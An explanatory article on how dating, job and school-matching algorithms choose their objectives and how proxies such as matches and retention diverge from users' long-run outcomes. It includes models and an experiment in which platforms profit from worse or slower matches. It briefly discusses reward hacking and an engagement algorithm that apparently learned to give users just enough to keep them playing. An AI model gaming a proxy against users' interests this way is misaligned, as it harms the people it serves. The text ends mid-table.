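# Matching algorithms and users' long-run outcomes in dating, work and schooling

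## What matching platforms do and what they are told to maximise

A matching platform introduces or assigns people to partners, employers or schools. The main kinds are dating apps, job sites and the admission systems of large school districts. They differ from shops and film services in that both sides usually have to agree or qualify. A possible spouse or employer can turn someone down, and an employer with one vacancy can hire only one applicant, whereas a million people can watch the same film at once.

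Matching services are now common. By 2020, about 30% of US adults had used a dating platform, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2021) cite in *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms*. Neilson reviewed 149 countries in *The Rise of Coordinated Choice and Assignment Systems in Education Markets* and found that 60% centrally coordinate admission to at least some schools or universities.

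Matching platforms use two basic designs. In recommendation, software ranks candidates and people choose among them. In central assignment, people submit ranked lists and an algorithm assigns the places.

### Recommendation

Dating apps and job boards mostly work by recommendation. Their software is called a reciprocal recommender because people on both sides receive suggestions and a match requires interest from both. In *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, Tomita and Yokoyama (2026) point out that ranking users therefore means distributing a scarce good, the chance of being seen. They treat maximising the number of matches as the platform's primary objective.

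A match is a mutual acceptance that the platform records, such as two likes on a dating app, a message and a reply on a job site, or the offer of a seat in a school system. It comes before any relationship, job or education, and may not lead to one.

The companies describe their rankings in general terms. Hinge, a dating app, combines users' stated preferences with their past likes and matches to predict whom a user might like and who would probably like that user back. Tinder says that using the app is the most important factor. It favours people who are active at the same time, then takes account of distance, interests, similar photos and past likes.

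The calculation underneath is simple. For each pair, the software estimates

*chance of a match = chance that one side makes contact × chance that the other side replies, once contacted.*

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) gives a formula for scoring candidates on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform where recruiters choose whom to write to from a ranked list. The score is the probability that the recruiter writes to a candidate multiplied by the probability that the candidate answers. Suppose these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10 for Aiko, and 0.15 and 0.60 for Kenji. Aiko scores 0.03 and Kenji scores 0.09, so Kenji ranks higher even though the recruiter is twice as likely to write to Aiko. Ranking everyone this way maximises the expected total number of matches. That total is the system's objective, meaning the quantity it is built to maximise.

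CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with over 1.5 million cumulative users, uses a longer version of the same product of probabilities. Men there usually make the first move. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes the score, which multiplies four probabilities: that the man logs in, that he likes the woman's profile, that she logs in, and that she likes him back. The researchers simulated different rankings for about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, using the platform's own predictions. Ranking by the man's likes alone gave an average of 5.4 likes and 0.040 matches. Ranking by the full product gave about a third fewer likes (3.7) but three times as many matches (0.123), so a team that judged the rankings by likes would have chosen the one that produced fewer matches.

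The number of matches is also a flawed measure. Ranking by the full product recommends the same small group of women to many men, and those women cannot pursue every match. Sekiya and colleagues therefore discount matches with overloaded women. They assume that a woman pursues one match a day, picked at random, so if she can expect three matches that day, each counts for about 0.32. When they capped every woman's expected matches at 1.5 a day, the average number of matches fell from 0.123 to 0.093, while the discounted number rose from 0.058 to 0.062. The discount rests on an assumption about attention rather than on data from following couples, but it suggests that more matches can mean worse prospects for each.

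### Central assignment

School systems more often use central assignment. New York City has run its high-school admissions this way since the 2003–04 school year. According to the New York City Independent Budget Office's *Preferences and Outcomes*, the algorithm's explicit goal is to place as many students as possible in programmes they rank highly, given the available seats and the programmes' admission priorities. These priorities are rules about which students come first, such as those who live nearby or have a sibling at the school.

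The standard method is deferred acceptance, which Che, Grenet and He (2025) describe in *Allocating Students to Schools*. Every pupil applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and a school may then drop someone it was holding in favour of a new applicant with higher priority. The rounds continue until no school rejects anyone. Acceptance is called "deferred" because places become final only at that point.

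One of their examples has three pupils, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, and three schools, here called North, Park and Hill, with one place each.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | North | Hill |
| Ben | North | Park | Hill |
| Cleo | North | Park | Hill |

| School | Highest priority | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
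| Park | Ben | Ana | Cleo |
| Hill | Ana | Ben | Cleo |

1. Ana applies to Park, which holds her. Ben and Cleo both apply to North, which holds Cleo and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to Park. He has priority over Ana there, so Park holds Ben and drops Ana.
3. Ana applies to North. She has priority over Cleo there, so North holds Ana and drops Cleo.
4. Cleo applies to Park, which keeps Ben.
5. Cleo applies to Hill, which has a free place.

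Ana is assigned to North, Ben to Park and Cleo to Hill. Ana and Ben would each get their first choice by swapping, but the algorithm rules this out because Cleo also wanted North and has priority over Ben there. Che and colleagues use the case to show that when a system respects every priority, some pupils may still be able to gain by trading places.

Under deferred acceptance, no pupil can do better by misstating their preferences, so New York City's Department of Education can advise parents, in *The Match*, to list programmes in their true order. An older method, immediate acceptance, makes places final in every round, so a pupil who is rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. In a laboratory experiment that Che and colleagues cite, about 80% of participants misreported their preferences under this older method. However, Neilson finds that in practice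 most systems around the world have features, such as a limit on the number of choices, that reward families for being strategic.

School matching is judged by how high the assigned school ranks on the family's list. When New York published its results in 2023, Chalkbeat's *NYC school admission offers are out. Here’s what the numbers show* led with the share of eighth graders who got their top choice, roughly 48%. The list records what a family wants when it applies, and the algorithm does not take into account how the child later fares at the school.

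### From a profile shown to a life ten years on

A match comes early in a long chain of events. Later links take longer, and the platform gradually loses sight of them.

| Link | Who can observe it | Rough time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Profile or vacancy shown | Platform | Immediate |
| Like, application or first message | Platform and recipient | Seconds to days |
| Match: reply or second like; for schools, the offer of a seat | Platform and both sides | Hours to weeks; months for schools |
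| Date, interview or first day at school | The people who meet; a school authority; other platforms only if someone reports it | Days to months |
| Relationship, job held or year of schooling | The couple; worker and employer; pupil and school | Months to a few years |
| State of life: still together, earnings, schooling completed, satisfaction | The person; surveys and official records in part | About ten years |

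The last rows hold the long-run outcome, meaning how the match turns out over years. Most matches end long before that point. Zhang and Yasseri, two Oxford researchers whose work the NZ Herald reported, analysed about 2 million conversations among 400,000 heterosexual US users of a dating app. In about half of the conversations, the other person never answered. When both people wrote, they exchanged phone numbers about 19% of the time, or in roughly one in ten of all conversations. *This is How Many Tinder Matches It Takes* (Lehmiller, 2021) describes a survey of 269 young adults in Norway, which likewise found that large numbers of Tinder matches led to few dates in person. Both studies are some years old, and the exact rates have probably changed.

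The companies have long known about this gap in their data. In 2018 Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, complained in VentureBeat's *Hinge now wants to know how your date went* that dating apps could follow people only as far as the match and had no information on how the dates went. Hinge then began asking users who had exchanged phone numbers whether they had met. Even so, when Hinge introduced a new recommender in 2025, it reported the result in *Evolving Together* as a double-digit percentage rise in matches.

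Job sites can track outcomes a little further. When Indeed tested adding AI-written explanations to its job suggestions, it measured started applications, which rose by at least 20%, and success at later stages of hiring, which rose by at least 13%. Indeed seems to depend on reports to learn about the hire itself, since it advertises that sponsored jobs are more likely to "report a hire". It is even harder for job sites to know whether the worker is still in the job, and better off, three years later.

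More likes do not necessarily lead to more matches or conversation. In January 2026 Sekiya and colleagues switched on their capped ranking in the region around Tokyo for two weeks and compared it with two other regions. Women received more likes, but the change in their chance of a match was too small to distinguish from zero, and messaging after a match fell slightly. The researchers attribute this to the most sought-after 0.1% of cases (each case being one woman on one day), which had drawn a disproportionate share of likes and very little conversation. When they excluded those cases, the chance of a match rose. The explanation is plausible, but they excluded the cases after seeing the results, and a comparison of so few regions can only be suggestive. The study also followed outcomes for only two weeks.

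Platforms also track retention, the share of users who are still active, or still paying, after a set period. Churn is when a user stops being active or stops paying, for whatever reason. Some platforms now adjust their rankings to reduce churn. Ute and colleagues tested such a change and counted users as churned if they had logged in during the four weeks before the experiment but not during the four weeks of the experiment. This definition counts a person who found a job in the first days and never came back the same way as one who gave up. Login records alone cannot identify exit by success, which is leaving because one has found what one came for. The theoretical model of Immorlica and colleagues distinguishes users who leave with a partner from those who leave unmatched after some event in their lives.

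### Goodhart's law

Likes, matches and retention are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters. Platforms have to use them because they can't wait ten years to see how a match turns out before deciding which profile to show tonight. Problems start when software optimises hard for a proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

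*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a score as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that also raises the score. In dating, the true quality could be lasting fit and the spurious feature an attractive photo, with equal weights. If Dana has a fit of 0.8 and a photo worth 0.3, she scores 0.55. If Eli has a fit of 0.4 and a photo worth 0.9, he scores 0.65 and ranks above Dana despite being the worse fit. Across all users the score may still be a decent guide to fit, but the top of the list, which is the part people see, fills up with people whose scores overstate their fit.

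How bad this gets depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that stricter selection keeps helping if extreme values are more common in true quality than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, stricter selection first stops being useful and can then do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for AI agents in general, that optimising a flawed proxy within tight enough limits can still improve on the starting point.

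*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists Manheim and Garrabrant's four ways that a measure can stop tracking the goal it stands for. All four are easy to imagine on a matching platform.

- **Regressional:** the highest scores are partly luck, as with Eli's photo.
- **Extremal:** a relation that holds for ordinary users fails at the far end, as with the CoupLink women who drew the most likes and hardly any conversation.
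- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal used to go together, but pushing up the one does nothing for the other. An app that drafted its users' replies would get more replies and perhaps no more couples.
- **Adversarial:** people learn what counts and play to it, for instance by liking every profile to collect matches.

AI researchers call this a misspecified objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines an objective as misspecified whenever it ranks the options differently from the true goal. The software does exactly what its designers asked, so the fault lies in the objective they gave it. Nobody needs to intend any harm, and a better optimiser doesn't fix the problem, because it is also better at finding the places where the objective and the true goal disagree.

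Not every proxy is a bad one. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments with the French public employment service. A ranking based on predicted applications did only modestly worse than one designed around job seekers' expected gains, and both clearly beat the service's existing algorithms. But the researchers inferred those gains from which vacancies people chose to apply for, not from how the jobs worked out.

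A platform's objective can differ from a user's interests over a decade. One possible reason is that the outcomes that matter happen too late, and too far from the platform, for anyone to train an algorithm on them. Another is money, since a company that charges by the month may earn more from people who are still looking. These problems have different remedies. School districts are a useful comparison because they don't sell subscriptions. If their assignments also fall short of what serves children in the long run, the profit motive cannot be the whole explanation.

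## How a ranking algorithm is built to keep users

In 2026, two research teams designed rankings to reduce churn rather than maximize the number of matches. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues propose an algorithm called Matching for Retention (MRet) and test it in simulations, some of which use data from a large Japanese dating platform. Ute and colleagues tested a simpler rule on real users of the job platform Wantedly Visit.

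Both teams start from the same pattern in the platforms' records. People with few or no recent matches are much more likely to leave, and the first few matches make far more difference to whether they stay than later ones. But a ranking that maximises total matches counts a popular user's twentieth match the same as someone else's first.

Kishimoto and colleagues write that retention on a subscription service "directly corresponds to profit". They add that men are often the paying side of a dating app, so a company might want to give men's retention more weight, although their own formula treats both sides equally.

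### Matching for Retention

MRet first estimates a retention curve, f(x, m), which is the probability that user x stays on the platform after receiving m matches. It estimates the curve from past users' profiles, activity and match counts, so different kinds of people can have different curves.

Suppose a certain kind of user has a 50% chance of staying with no matches, 70% with one, 85% with three and 87% with four. The platform has one slot to fill in the list of a man who already has so many matches that another will not affect whether he stays. It can show him Nora, who has no matches and a 50% chance of matching with him, or Lea, who has three matches and a 90% chance. Showing him Nora raises her expected matches from 0 to 0.5 and her chance of staying from 50% to about 60%. Showing him Lea raises her chance of staying from 85% to just under 87%. A ranking that maximises matches would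 pick Lea, but MRet would pick Nora.

Usually the person looking at the list has something to gain as well, so the full objective (the paper's equation 9) adds up both sides:

*gain from a list = rise in the viewer's chance of staying + rise in the chance of staying of each person on the list*

Kishimoto and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates for a single slot. Candidate A would gain the most from being shown, while the viewer would gain the most from seeing candidate B. Showing either one raises the combined chances that the viewer and the candidate stay by 50 percentage points. Showing candidate C raises them by 60 points, so MRet shows C, even though C is not the best choice for either side alone.

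Longer lists are harder to choose because the value of the viewer's matches isn't proportional to their number. Each candidate's value therefore depends on who else is on the list, so the software can't simply score candidates one by one. Finding the best list is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

The researchers get around this by assuming that the curve is concave, meaning that each extra match adds no more to the chance of staying than the one before. They can then prove that the gain from a list never falls below a certain minimum, and that the software can make this minimum as large as possible by giving each candidate a separate score and sorting. For viewer x and candidate y, the score is

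*score of y = f(x, m + A·r) ÷ A + [f(y, n + r) − f(y, n)]*

Here r is the chance that the two match, and m and n are the numbers of matches that x and y already have. A is the total visibility of the list, where the top place counts as 1 and lower places count for less. The first term is y's value calculated as if copies of y filled the whole list. The second is the rise in y's own chance of staying if y gets the top place. Sorting by score is a shortcut, but it seems to lose little. In a test with 20 users on each side, small enough for a computer to try every possible list, it did almost exactly as well as the best lists.

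In their main simulation, with 1,000 artificial users on each side, Kishimoto and colleagues compared MRet with a ranking that maximises matches, a random ranking and FairCo, an earlier method that gives people exposure in proportion to how likely others are to match with them. The match-maximising ranking produced by far the most matches but kept about the same share of users as the random one. MRet kept the most users, with about 70% as many matches as the match-maximising ranking. FairCo did worse than MRet because it spread matches without accounting for how many each person needed to stay.

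This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the rule for when simulated users left and made it depend on match counts in the way that MRet exploits. The simulation shows that the algorithm works if people behave this way, but it doesn't test whether they do.

The test with dating data gives a partial answer. The researchers took 1,000 men and 1,000 women who had been relatively active on the platform and estimated the chance of a match for pairs who had never interacted. To draw the retention curves, they used 60,000 other records, sorted men and women into five groups each, and calculated the share of each group that returned at each match count. Users counted as returning if they logged in during February 2025 and again in March. MRet again kept the most users, even though these curves were not always concave. Maximising matches now came second, well ahead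 of FairCo and the random ranking, because matches were so rare that a method that did not prioritise them left almost everyone without any.

Still, nobody on the platform ever saw a list made by MRet. The curves also come from observational data, and people who open an app every day will both collect more matches and be more likely to open it next month. Some of the apparent effect of matches on retention is probably a difference between keen and half-hearted users, and only an experiment can separate that difference from the effect of the matches themselves.

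### The trial on Wantedly Visit

Ute and colleagues ran an experiment between 10 November and 8 December 2025 on Wantedly Visit, where recruiters' first messages to candidates are called scouts. They found that receiving few scouts was an early sign that a candidate would stop using the service, and treated anyone with fewer than three recent scouts as at risk.

The rule keeps the existing ranking and adds a bonus to the scores of users at risk of leaving. A user gets the bonus only for vacancies where the predicted chance of a match is already above a minimum, so that recruiters aren't shown people they are unlikely to hire. The bonus also shrinks each time the user appears near the top of a list, which stops the software from replacing one overexposed group with another. For example, a bonus that starts at 0.10 and halves with each appearance is worth 0.05 after one and 0.025 after two.

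The researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 recruiters to the adjusted ranking and about 3,000 to the old one, then compared churn among the roughly 20,000 job seekers shown to each group. The odds of churn were 4.3% lower under the adjusted ranking. If 30% of job seekers would have left under the old ranking, about 29.1% would leave under the adjusted one.

The effect could easily be due to chance. The p-value was 0.128, so a difference at least this large would occur about 13% of the time even if the bonus did nothing. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.90 to 1.01 for the odds ratio, which is consistent with either a useful reduction in churn or none.

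The design may also have hidden part of any effect, because about two-thirds of the job seekers in each group had also appeared in lists shown to recruiters in the other group. Among those who had appeared in only one group's lists, the odds ratio was similar, at 0.948, but the sample was much smaller and the uncertainty greater (p = 0.223). The estimates were slightly better for people with zero to two previous scouts than for those with three or more, as hoped, but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

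| Outcome | Estimated effect of the adjusted ranking | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers' churn | Odds 0.957 times as high | 0.128 |
| Total matches | 5.4% higher | Not significant |
| Companies' churn, among those whose contracts ended | 0.006 higher | 0.77 |

Ute and colleagues designed the rule to reduce churn rather than to produce more matches, so the increase in matches would be interesting if it held up. They suggest that spreading recruiters' attention may relieve congestion around the most visible candidates. Sekiya and colleagues describe similar congestion on CoupLink. But Ute and colleagues did not check whether the users who got the bonus received more scouts or matches, so the trial does not show how the rule works, if it works at all.

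### When staying is good for the user

In practice, the methods in both papers mostly move attention from people who have plenty of it to people who have almost none. A woman with no matches can't meet anyone through a dating app, and a job seeker whom no recruiter contacts can't get hired through one. One more match makes such people more likely to stay and more likely to get what they came for.

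There is some evidence that being ignored by other users makes people leave dating services dissatisfied. *Positive Customer Churn* (Dechant, Spann and Becker, 2019) combined survey answers and usage data from 1,369 online dating customers to separate those who left satisfied from those who left dissatisfied. *Churn Better to Whip Up Sales* (2020), a business blog's summary of the study, reports that people who sent many more messages than they received were less likely to leave satisfied and more likely to leave dissatisfied.

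Many users also leave early. Global Dating Insights' *69% of Dating Apps Are Uninstalled Within A Month* attributes this figure to the analytics firm AppsFlyer, based on new installations in 2025. It is unlikely that most of those people had found a partner within a month, so a ranking that kept some of them by finding them a first match would probably help them.

The case for retaining users is weaker once they start getting matches. In a 2026 poll by the research firm SSRS, 58% of Americans who had ever used online dating said their main reason was to find an exclusive partner, and people who find one normally leave.

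### Two ways of leaving

MRet's retention curve depends on the kind of user and how many matches they have had, but not on how those matches turned out. Each match adds one to the count, whether it led to a marriage or an insult. If a user marries a match and stops logging in, that departure lowers the curve for similar users.

The login-based measure in the Wantedly trial has the same weakness, since it cannot separate people who found a job from people who gave up. Conversely, someone who logged in once on 10 November to read a recruiter's message counts as retained, whether he later got the job or gave up the next morning. Scouts also give people a reason to log in, so a rule that brings people more scouts could reduce measured churn without bringing anyone closer to a job.

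Economists have run into this problem with unemployment records. In *The Spike at Benefit Exhaustion*, Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) found that when people's unemployment benefits ran out in Austria, the rate at which they left the unemployment register rose by over 200%, but the rate at which they started new jobs rose by only 20%. Anyone who treated leaving the register as finding work would have greatly overestimated the rise in job-finding.

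An invented example shows how the same confusion can change a ranking. A dating app has three kinds of user. "Settlers" want a lasting relationship and tend to commit quickly, "browsers" like to keep looking, and "popular" users already have ten matches. The table shows what happens to 100 people in each situation over a month. The numbers are exaggerated to make the effect clear, and the example assumes that the extra match causes the differences.

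| Users | Matches | Still active | Left with a partner | Left discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Settlers | 1 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| Browsers | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Browsers | 1 | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| Popular | 10 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Popular | 11 | 90 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the app has one slot to fill, and the viewer is equally likely to match with a settler, a browser or a popular user and would gain equally from each. The ranking then depends only on how much each candidate would gain.

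| Who gets the extra match | Gain if only staying counts | Gain if leaving with a partner counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Settler | 2 | 27 |
| Browser | 15 | 18 |
| Popular user | 0 | 1 |

If the app measures only who is still active, it ranks the browser first, because a match makes browsers much more likely to stay but hardly changes how many settlers stay. If it also distinguishes users who leave because they succeeded from those who leave discouraged, the settler ranks first. The popular user ranks last under both measures. Retention is therefore a good enough guide for shifting attention towards neglected users, but it doesn't reliably show which of them to help first.

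The error grows as the app gets better at finding people partners. If 40 of the settlers with a match had left with a partner instead of 25, and the same 13 had left discouraged, only 47 would still be active. The gain from giving a settler a match would then be minus 13, and an algorithm that maximised retention would avoid showing settlers to anyone, because people like them tend to leave after a match.

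Nothing suggests that this has happened on the Japanese dating platform, where people with more matches were, on the whole, more likely to come back. But that average can hide a group of users who are less likely to return when they have more matches, and MRet fits its curves to different kinds of user to pick up such differences. Kishimoto and colleagues note that a curve may peak, after which more matches no longer help retention.

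### Labelling the exits

The remedy in the example is to label each departure, and dating companies have known for years that they need to do this. In an old, undated Mixpanel interview, *Hinge’s “good churn” connects 50,000 dates a week*, Devin Markell, then Hinge's data lead, distinguished "good" from "bad" churn. The interviewer described a hypothetical month in which 20% of Hinge's users leave, and a survey shows that 70% of those who left had started dating someone they met on the app and left for that reason. The retention figure alone would look alarming, but 14% of all users would have left happy and 6% for other reasons.

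Some platforms already collect labels for why users leave. Tapple, a Japanese dating app, advertises that 12,000 people a month find a partner. The figure counts users who chose "found a partner on Tapple" in the app's exit survey. A company with such a survey could also use the answers in its retention curve.

The labels would have gaps, though, because an exit survey reaches only people who formally close their accounts, and many just stop opening the app. INFORMS's *It's not you, it's me* (2018) reports on research by Eva Ascarza, Oded Netzer and a colleague into businesses where some customers say they are leaving and others leave silently. If people who have found a partner are more likely to close their accounts, the survey will make the app look more successful than it is. A company could reduce this bias by contacting a random sample of silent leavers, though many would not reply.

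"Success" is also too broad a label. *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* surveyed French job seekers, of whom only about 15% responded.

*Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (2026) reports that an average of 13.5% of respondents had found a job and were satisfied, 18.4% had found one and were not satisfied, 7.3% had stopped looking, and the rest were still searching. Only about a third of those no longer searching were satisfied with a new job. A platform that counted every hire as a success would be wrong about how most of the people hired felt, and it would have no information about their situation several years later.

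Even with perfect labels, the company would have to decide how much a user who leaves with a partner counts compared with one who stays another month. In the example, the two counted equally. If leaving with a partner instead counts for a fraction w of a retained user, a match is worth 2 + 25w for a settler and 15 + 3w for a browser, so the settler comes first only if w is above about 0.59. An ordinary retention objective sets w at zero. A company that charges by the month loses a paying customer each time a user leaves with a partner.

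## When a platform earns more from worse matches

Whether that loss makes poor matching profitable depends on the other effects of worse matching. Disappointed users may quit, discourage their friends from joining or switch to a rival, and a company may be able to charge more for a better service. Economists have built several models of how well a company would choose to match its users, and have reached different conclusions.

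### A break-even calculation

Suppose the users of a dating app pay $20 a month, and 5% of them give up each month. A good matching algorithm finds partners for another 20% each month, so 25% leave, and the average user stays four months and pays $80. A poor algorithm finds partners for only 10% each month, so 15% leave, and the average user stays 6.7 months and pays $133. With the good algorithm, 80% of users eventually leave with a partner, compared with 67% with the poor one.

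This leaves out the customers that happy couples bring in. Let r be the number of new paying users that each success brings, and suppose that these newcomers behave like the original users and bring in others in turn. If a share g of users give up each month and a share s succeed, then

*revenue from one user and everyone who follows = monthly fee ÷ [g + s × (1 − r)]*

When r is 0.5, the good matcher earns $133 and the poor one earns $200. When r is 1, both earn $400. One new payer then replaces each person who leaves with a partner, so the company loses revenue only when people give up. When r is above 1, the good matcher earns more. At 1.1, for example, it earns $667 and the poor one earns $500.

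An r of 1 is hard for an established app to reach. A couple who met on the app count as two successes, so they would have to bring in two paying customers who would not have joined otherwise. A little-known new app could reach an r of 1 more easily.

Reputation can also affect how many people join who have no friends on the app. If word of mouth brings in nobody, a bad reputation would have to drive away more than 40% of newcomers before the poor matcher earned less than the good one. For that to happen, people would also have to recognise poor matching. They can see which of their friends found partners, but not how many more would have with a better ranking.

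### When bad matching drives people away

So far, the example has assumed that equal shares of users give up under both matchers. That is unlikely, because Kishimoto and colleagues found that people with few matches leave more often. The table leaves the good matcher unchanged, at $80 per user before referrals, and raises the share of users who give up under the poor matcher.

| Poor matcher's users who give up each month | Share who leave with a partner | Revenue per user, without referrals | r at which the two matchers earn the same |
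|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | $133 | 1.0 |
| 8% | 56% | $111 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 50% | $100 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 40% | $80 | 0 |
| 20% | 33% | $67 | Good matcher always earns more |

Each month, out of every 100 users, the poor matcher keeps ten whom the good matcher would have paired off. If its poor matches make more than ten extra users give up, it earns less than the good matcher, even without word of mouth.

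Discouragement is a better defence against terrible matching than against mediocre matching. Suppose a third matcher finds partners for only 5% a month, and 20% of its users give up. It earns $80 per user, the same as the good matcher, while a mediocre one with 10% success and 8% giving up earns $111. The retention data from Kishimoto and colleagues point the same way: once users have their first few matches, the company has less to fear from their leaving in disgust. (Those matches were mutual likes rather than partners, so the comparison is loose.)

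In *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2024) assume that nobody returns to a dating site after a worthless match or a perfect one, so a site that wants people to return aims for matches in between. They prove that users still get at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total benefit, however large the site grows, but in one of their examples the guaranteed fraction is only 18%.

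They also ran an experiment with 287 online participants, who played ten rounds of a "mining game". An algorithm assigned each player to a planet with a hidden average payout. Each round, the player could stay, ask for a different planet, or quit and collect 6 cents for each remaining round. One algorithm maximised the players' total payout, and the other maximised requests for a new planet, learning from players' past choices.

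Under the engagement algorithm, players made at least 50% more requests for a new planet and earned less, but the share who quit did not change significantly. In the version where good planets were scarcest, the average payout under this algorithm matched the 6 cents players could have received by quitting, even though the algorithm had no information about that amount. It had apparently learned to give players just enough to keep them playing. A ten-round game for pennies is very different from a search for a spouse, and players could not warn their friends about the algorithm. But the result counts against the idea that users will always leave an algorithm that serves them badly.

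### Couples who split up and come back

The break-even example assumes that a user who finds a partner never returns. In practice, some couples split up, and some of those people become paying customers again. This changes the meaning of r, because a company can raise it by making matches that don't last.

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a monopoly dating app whose users differ in taste rather than in how desirable they are. Each person has a place on a circle, and people who are closer together fit better. The app can tell only whether two people are within a certain distance, and it introduces only those who are. Couples leave the app, gradually learn how well they fit, and then either stay together for good or split up and pay a fee to return. Newcomers join free, so in the basic model all the app's income comes from people whose last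 match failed.

If γ is the share of matches that last, the average user goes through 1/γ − 1 failed matches before a lasting one, so

*profit per user = fee × (1/γ − 1)*

Suppose the fee is $40, the app introduces people up to 10 units apart, and couples split up if they turn out to be more than 5 units apart. Half of all matches last, and the average user pays the fee once.

If the app introduces people faster, users spend less time single after a breakup, so they become pickier and split up with anyone more than 4 units away. Only 40% of matches last, and the app earns $60 per user. If the app instead gets better at judging fit, it can rule out everyone more than 8 units away. Users also become a little pickier, perhaps splitting up beyond 4.4 units, but 55% of matches last and the app earns about $33 per user.

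These numbers are invented, but Antler and colleagues prove that faster search raises profit and better information about fit lowers it. Users gain from both. If users are patient enough, the fee also falls. The app therefore has a reason to invest in speed, but not to improve its predictions of fit or even to use all the information it already has.

The result still holds if the platform earns a small amount from advertising, and the part about fit also holds if the platform charges monthly fees. Antler and colleagues argue that the result also applies to job platforms, where a worker and an employer learn over time whether they suit each other.

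But the model's assumptions remove most of the incentives a platform could have to provide better information about fit. New users arrive at a constant rate regardless of match quality, so reputation has no effect. Every user prefers any partner the app would introduce to being alone, so nobody quits out of discouragement. The model gives good reason to think that the prospect of repeat custom discourages platforms from providing better information, but it can't show that this effect outweighs the incentives it leaves out.

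### Mismatches that lengthen the search

A platform can also make money by delaying a lasting match. Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, studies a monopoly platform whose users all agree on who is more desirable. The platform knows each user's rank and recommends one person per round. Users pay a fee or watch adverts in every round they search, and two users who accept each other leave for good.

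Each partner's value from a match is the product of the two partners' ranks, so total value is highest under assortative matching, which pairs people of the same rank.

In this example, high-ranked users score 2 and low-ranked users score 1, and the value of a match to each partner is the product of their two scores times $100. A match between two high-ranked people is therefore worth $400 to each of them, a mixed match $200 to each, and a match between two low-ranked people $100 to each. One high-ranked and six low-ranked people join each side of the market every round, and nobody leaves without a partner.

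If the platform pairs equals immediately and must charge everyone the same fee, it can charge no more than $100, the most that low-ranked users will pay. Each side's seven newcomers then pay $700 in total.

The platform can earn more by wasting high-ranked users' time. It cuts the fee to $80 a round but shows high-ranked users an equal only 40% of the time and a low-ranked person otherwise. They now need 2.5 rounds on average to find an equal, which costs them $200. They are just willing to hold out, because an equal is worth $200 more to them than a low-ranked partner. Low-ranked users see an equal 80% of the time and pay $100 on average. The seven newcomers now pay $800 in total. They all end up with a partner of the same rank as before, but later, and the high-ranked users pay more.

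With other mixes of users, the platform earns the most when some high-ranked people give up waiting and settle for low-ranked partners, so the matches are worse as well as slower. Gieselmann proves that, with two ranks and a single fee, a platform that finds it profitable to serve both ranks never matches users only within their own rank.

Advertising can have the same effect. Showing someone twice as many adverts brings in less than twice the revenue, so a platform can earn more by spreading the adverts over a longer search. This works as long as users are unlikely to leave for other reasons in the meantime.

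A platform needs data about its users to delay good matches deliberately, because without any it could only introduce people at random. If it knows users' ranks, it can introduce people who will turn each other down. Better data therefore doesn't guarantee better matches, since the company can use it either to find someone a good partner or to delay finding one.

Some low-ranked users also believe they are high-ranked. In Gieselmann's model, they reject their equals while high-ranked users reject them, so they keep searching and paying until they leave for some other reason. If there are enough of them, the platform gains by prolonging their search, even when it can charge each rank a different fee. The share needed can be small. With equal numbers of high- and low-ranked newcomers, the ranks used above and a 5% chance per round of leaving for other reasons, Gieselmann's formula puts it at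 about 6%.

Other users in the model foresee the delays and join anyway, because there is no other platform. The number of newcomers is again fixed, so a reputation for making people wait would not reduce it.

### When good matching earns the most

In the same model, the result reverses if the platform can set any price for each rank and users judge their own rank correctly. The platform then charges high-ranked users $400 and low-ranked users $100, pairs users of equal rank in the first round, and collects $1,000 from the seven newcomers. Since the first payment captures the full value of the match, the platform gains nothing by making anyone wait.

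That sounds unrealistic, because the platform has to know every user's rank and bill each one individually. Wittbrodt (2025), in *Optimal Platform Design*, drops the first requirement. In his model, which he has since revised, users' types are private, so a monopoly platform has to get people to sort themselves. He finds that the revenue-maximising platform is still assortative, even if it can collect fees only while users are unmatched, an arrangement that seems to reward delay.

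Wittbrodt assumes that types are complementary, meaning that a high type gains more from a better partner than a low type does. He also assumes transferable utility, meaning that partners can divide the gains from their match, as an employer and a worker do when they agree on a wage.

Gieselmann's two ranks can illustrate why sorting still pays, though they leave out the bargaining. Suppose the platform offers a $100 plan and a $300 plan, and introduces people only to others on the same plan. A high-ranked user would get a low-ranked partner worth $200 on the cheaper plan and a partner worth $400 on the expensive one. Either way the user comes out $100 ahead, so is just willing to choose the expensive plan. A low-ranked user gets at most $200 from any partner, so won't pay $300. Users sort themselves by rank, everyone has a match after one round, and the platform collects $900 without knowing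 anyone's rank.

| What the platform can charge | Whom it shows people | Revenue from one high-ranked and six low-ranked newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| A personal fee for each rank | Equals only | $1,000 |
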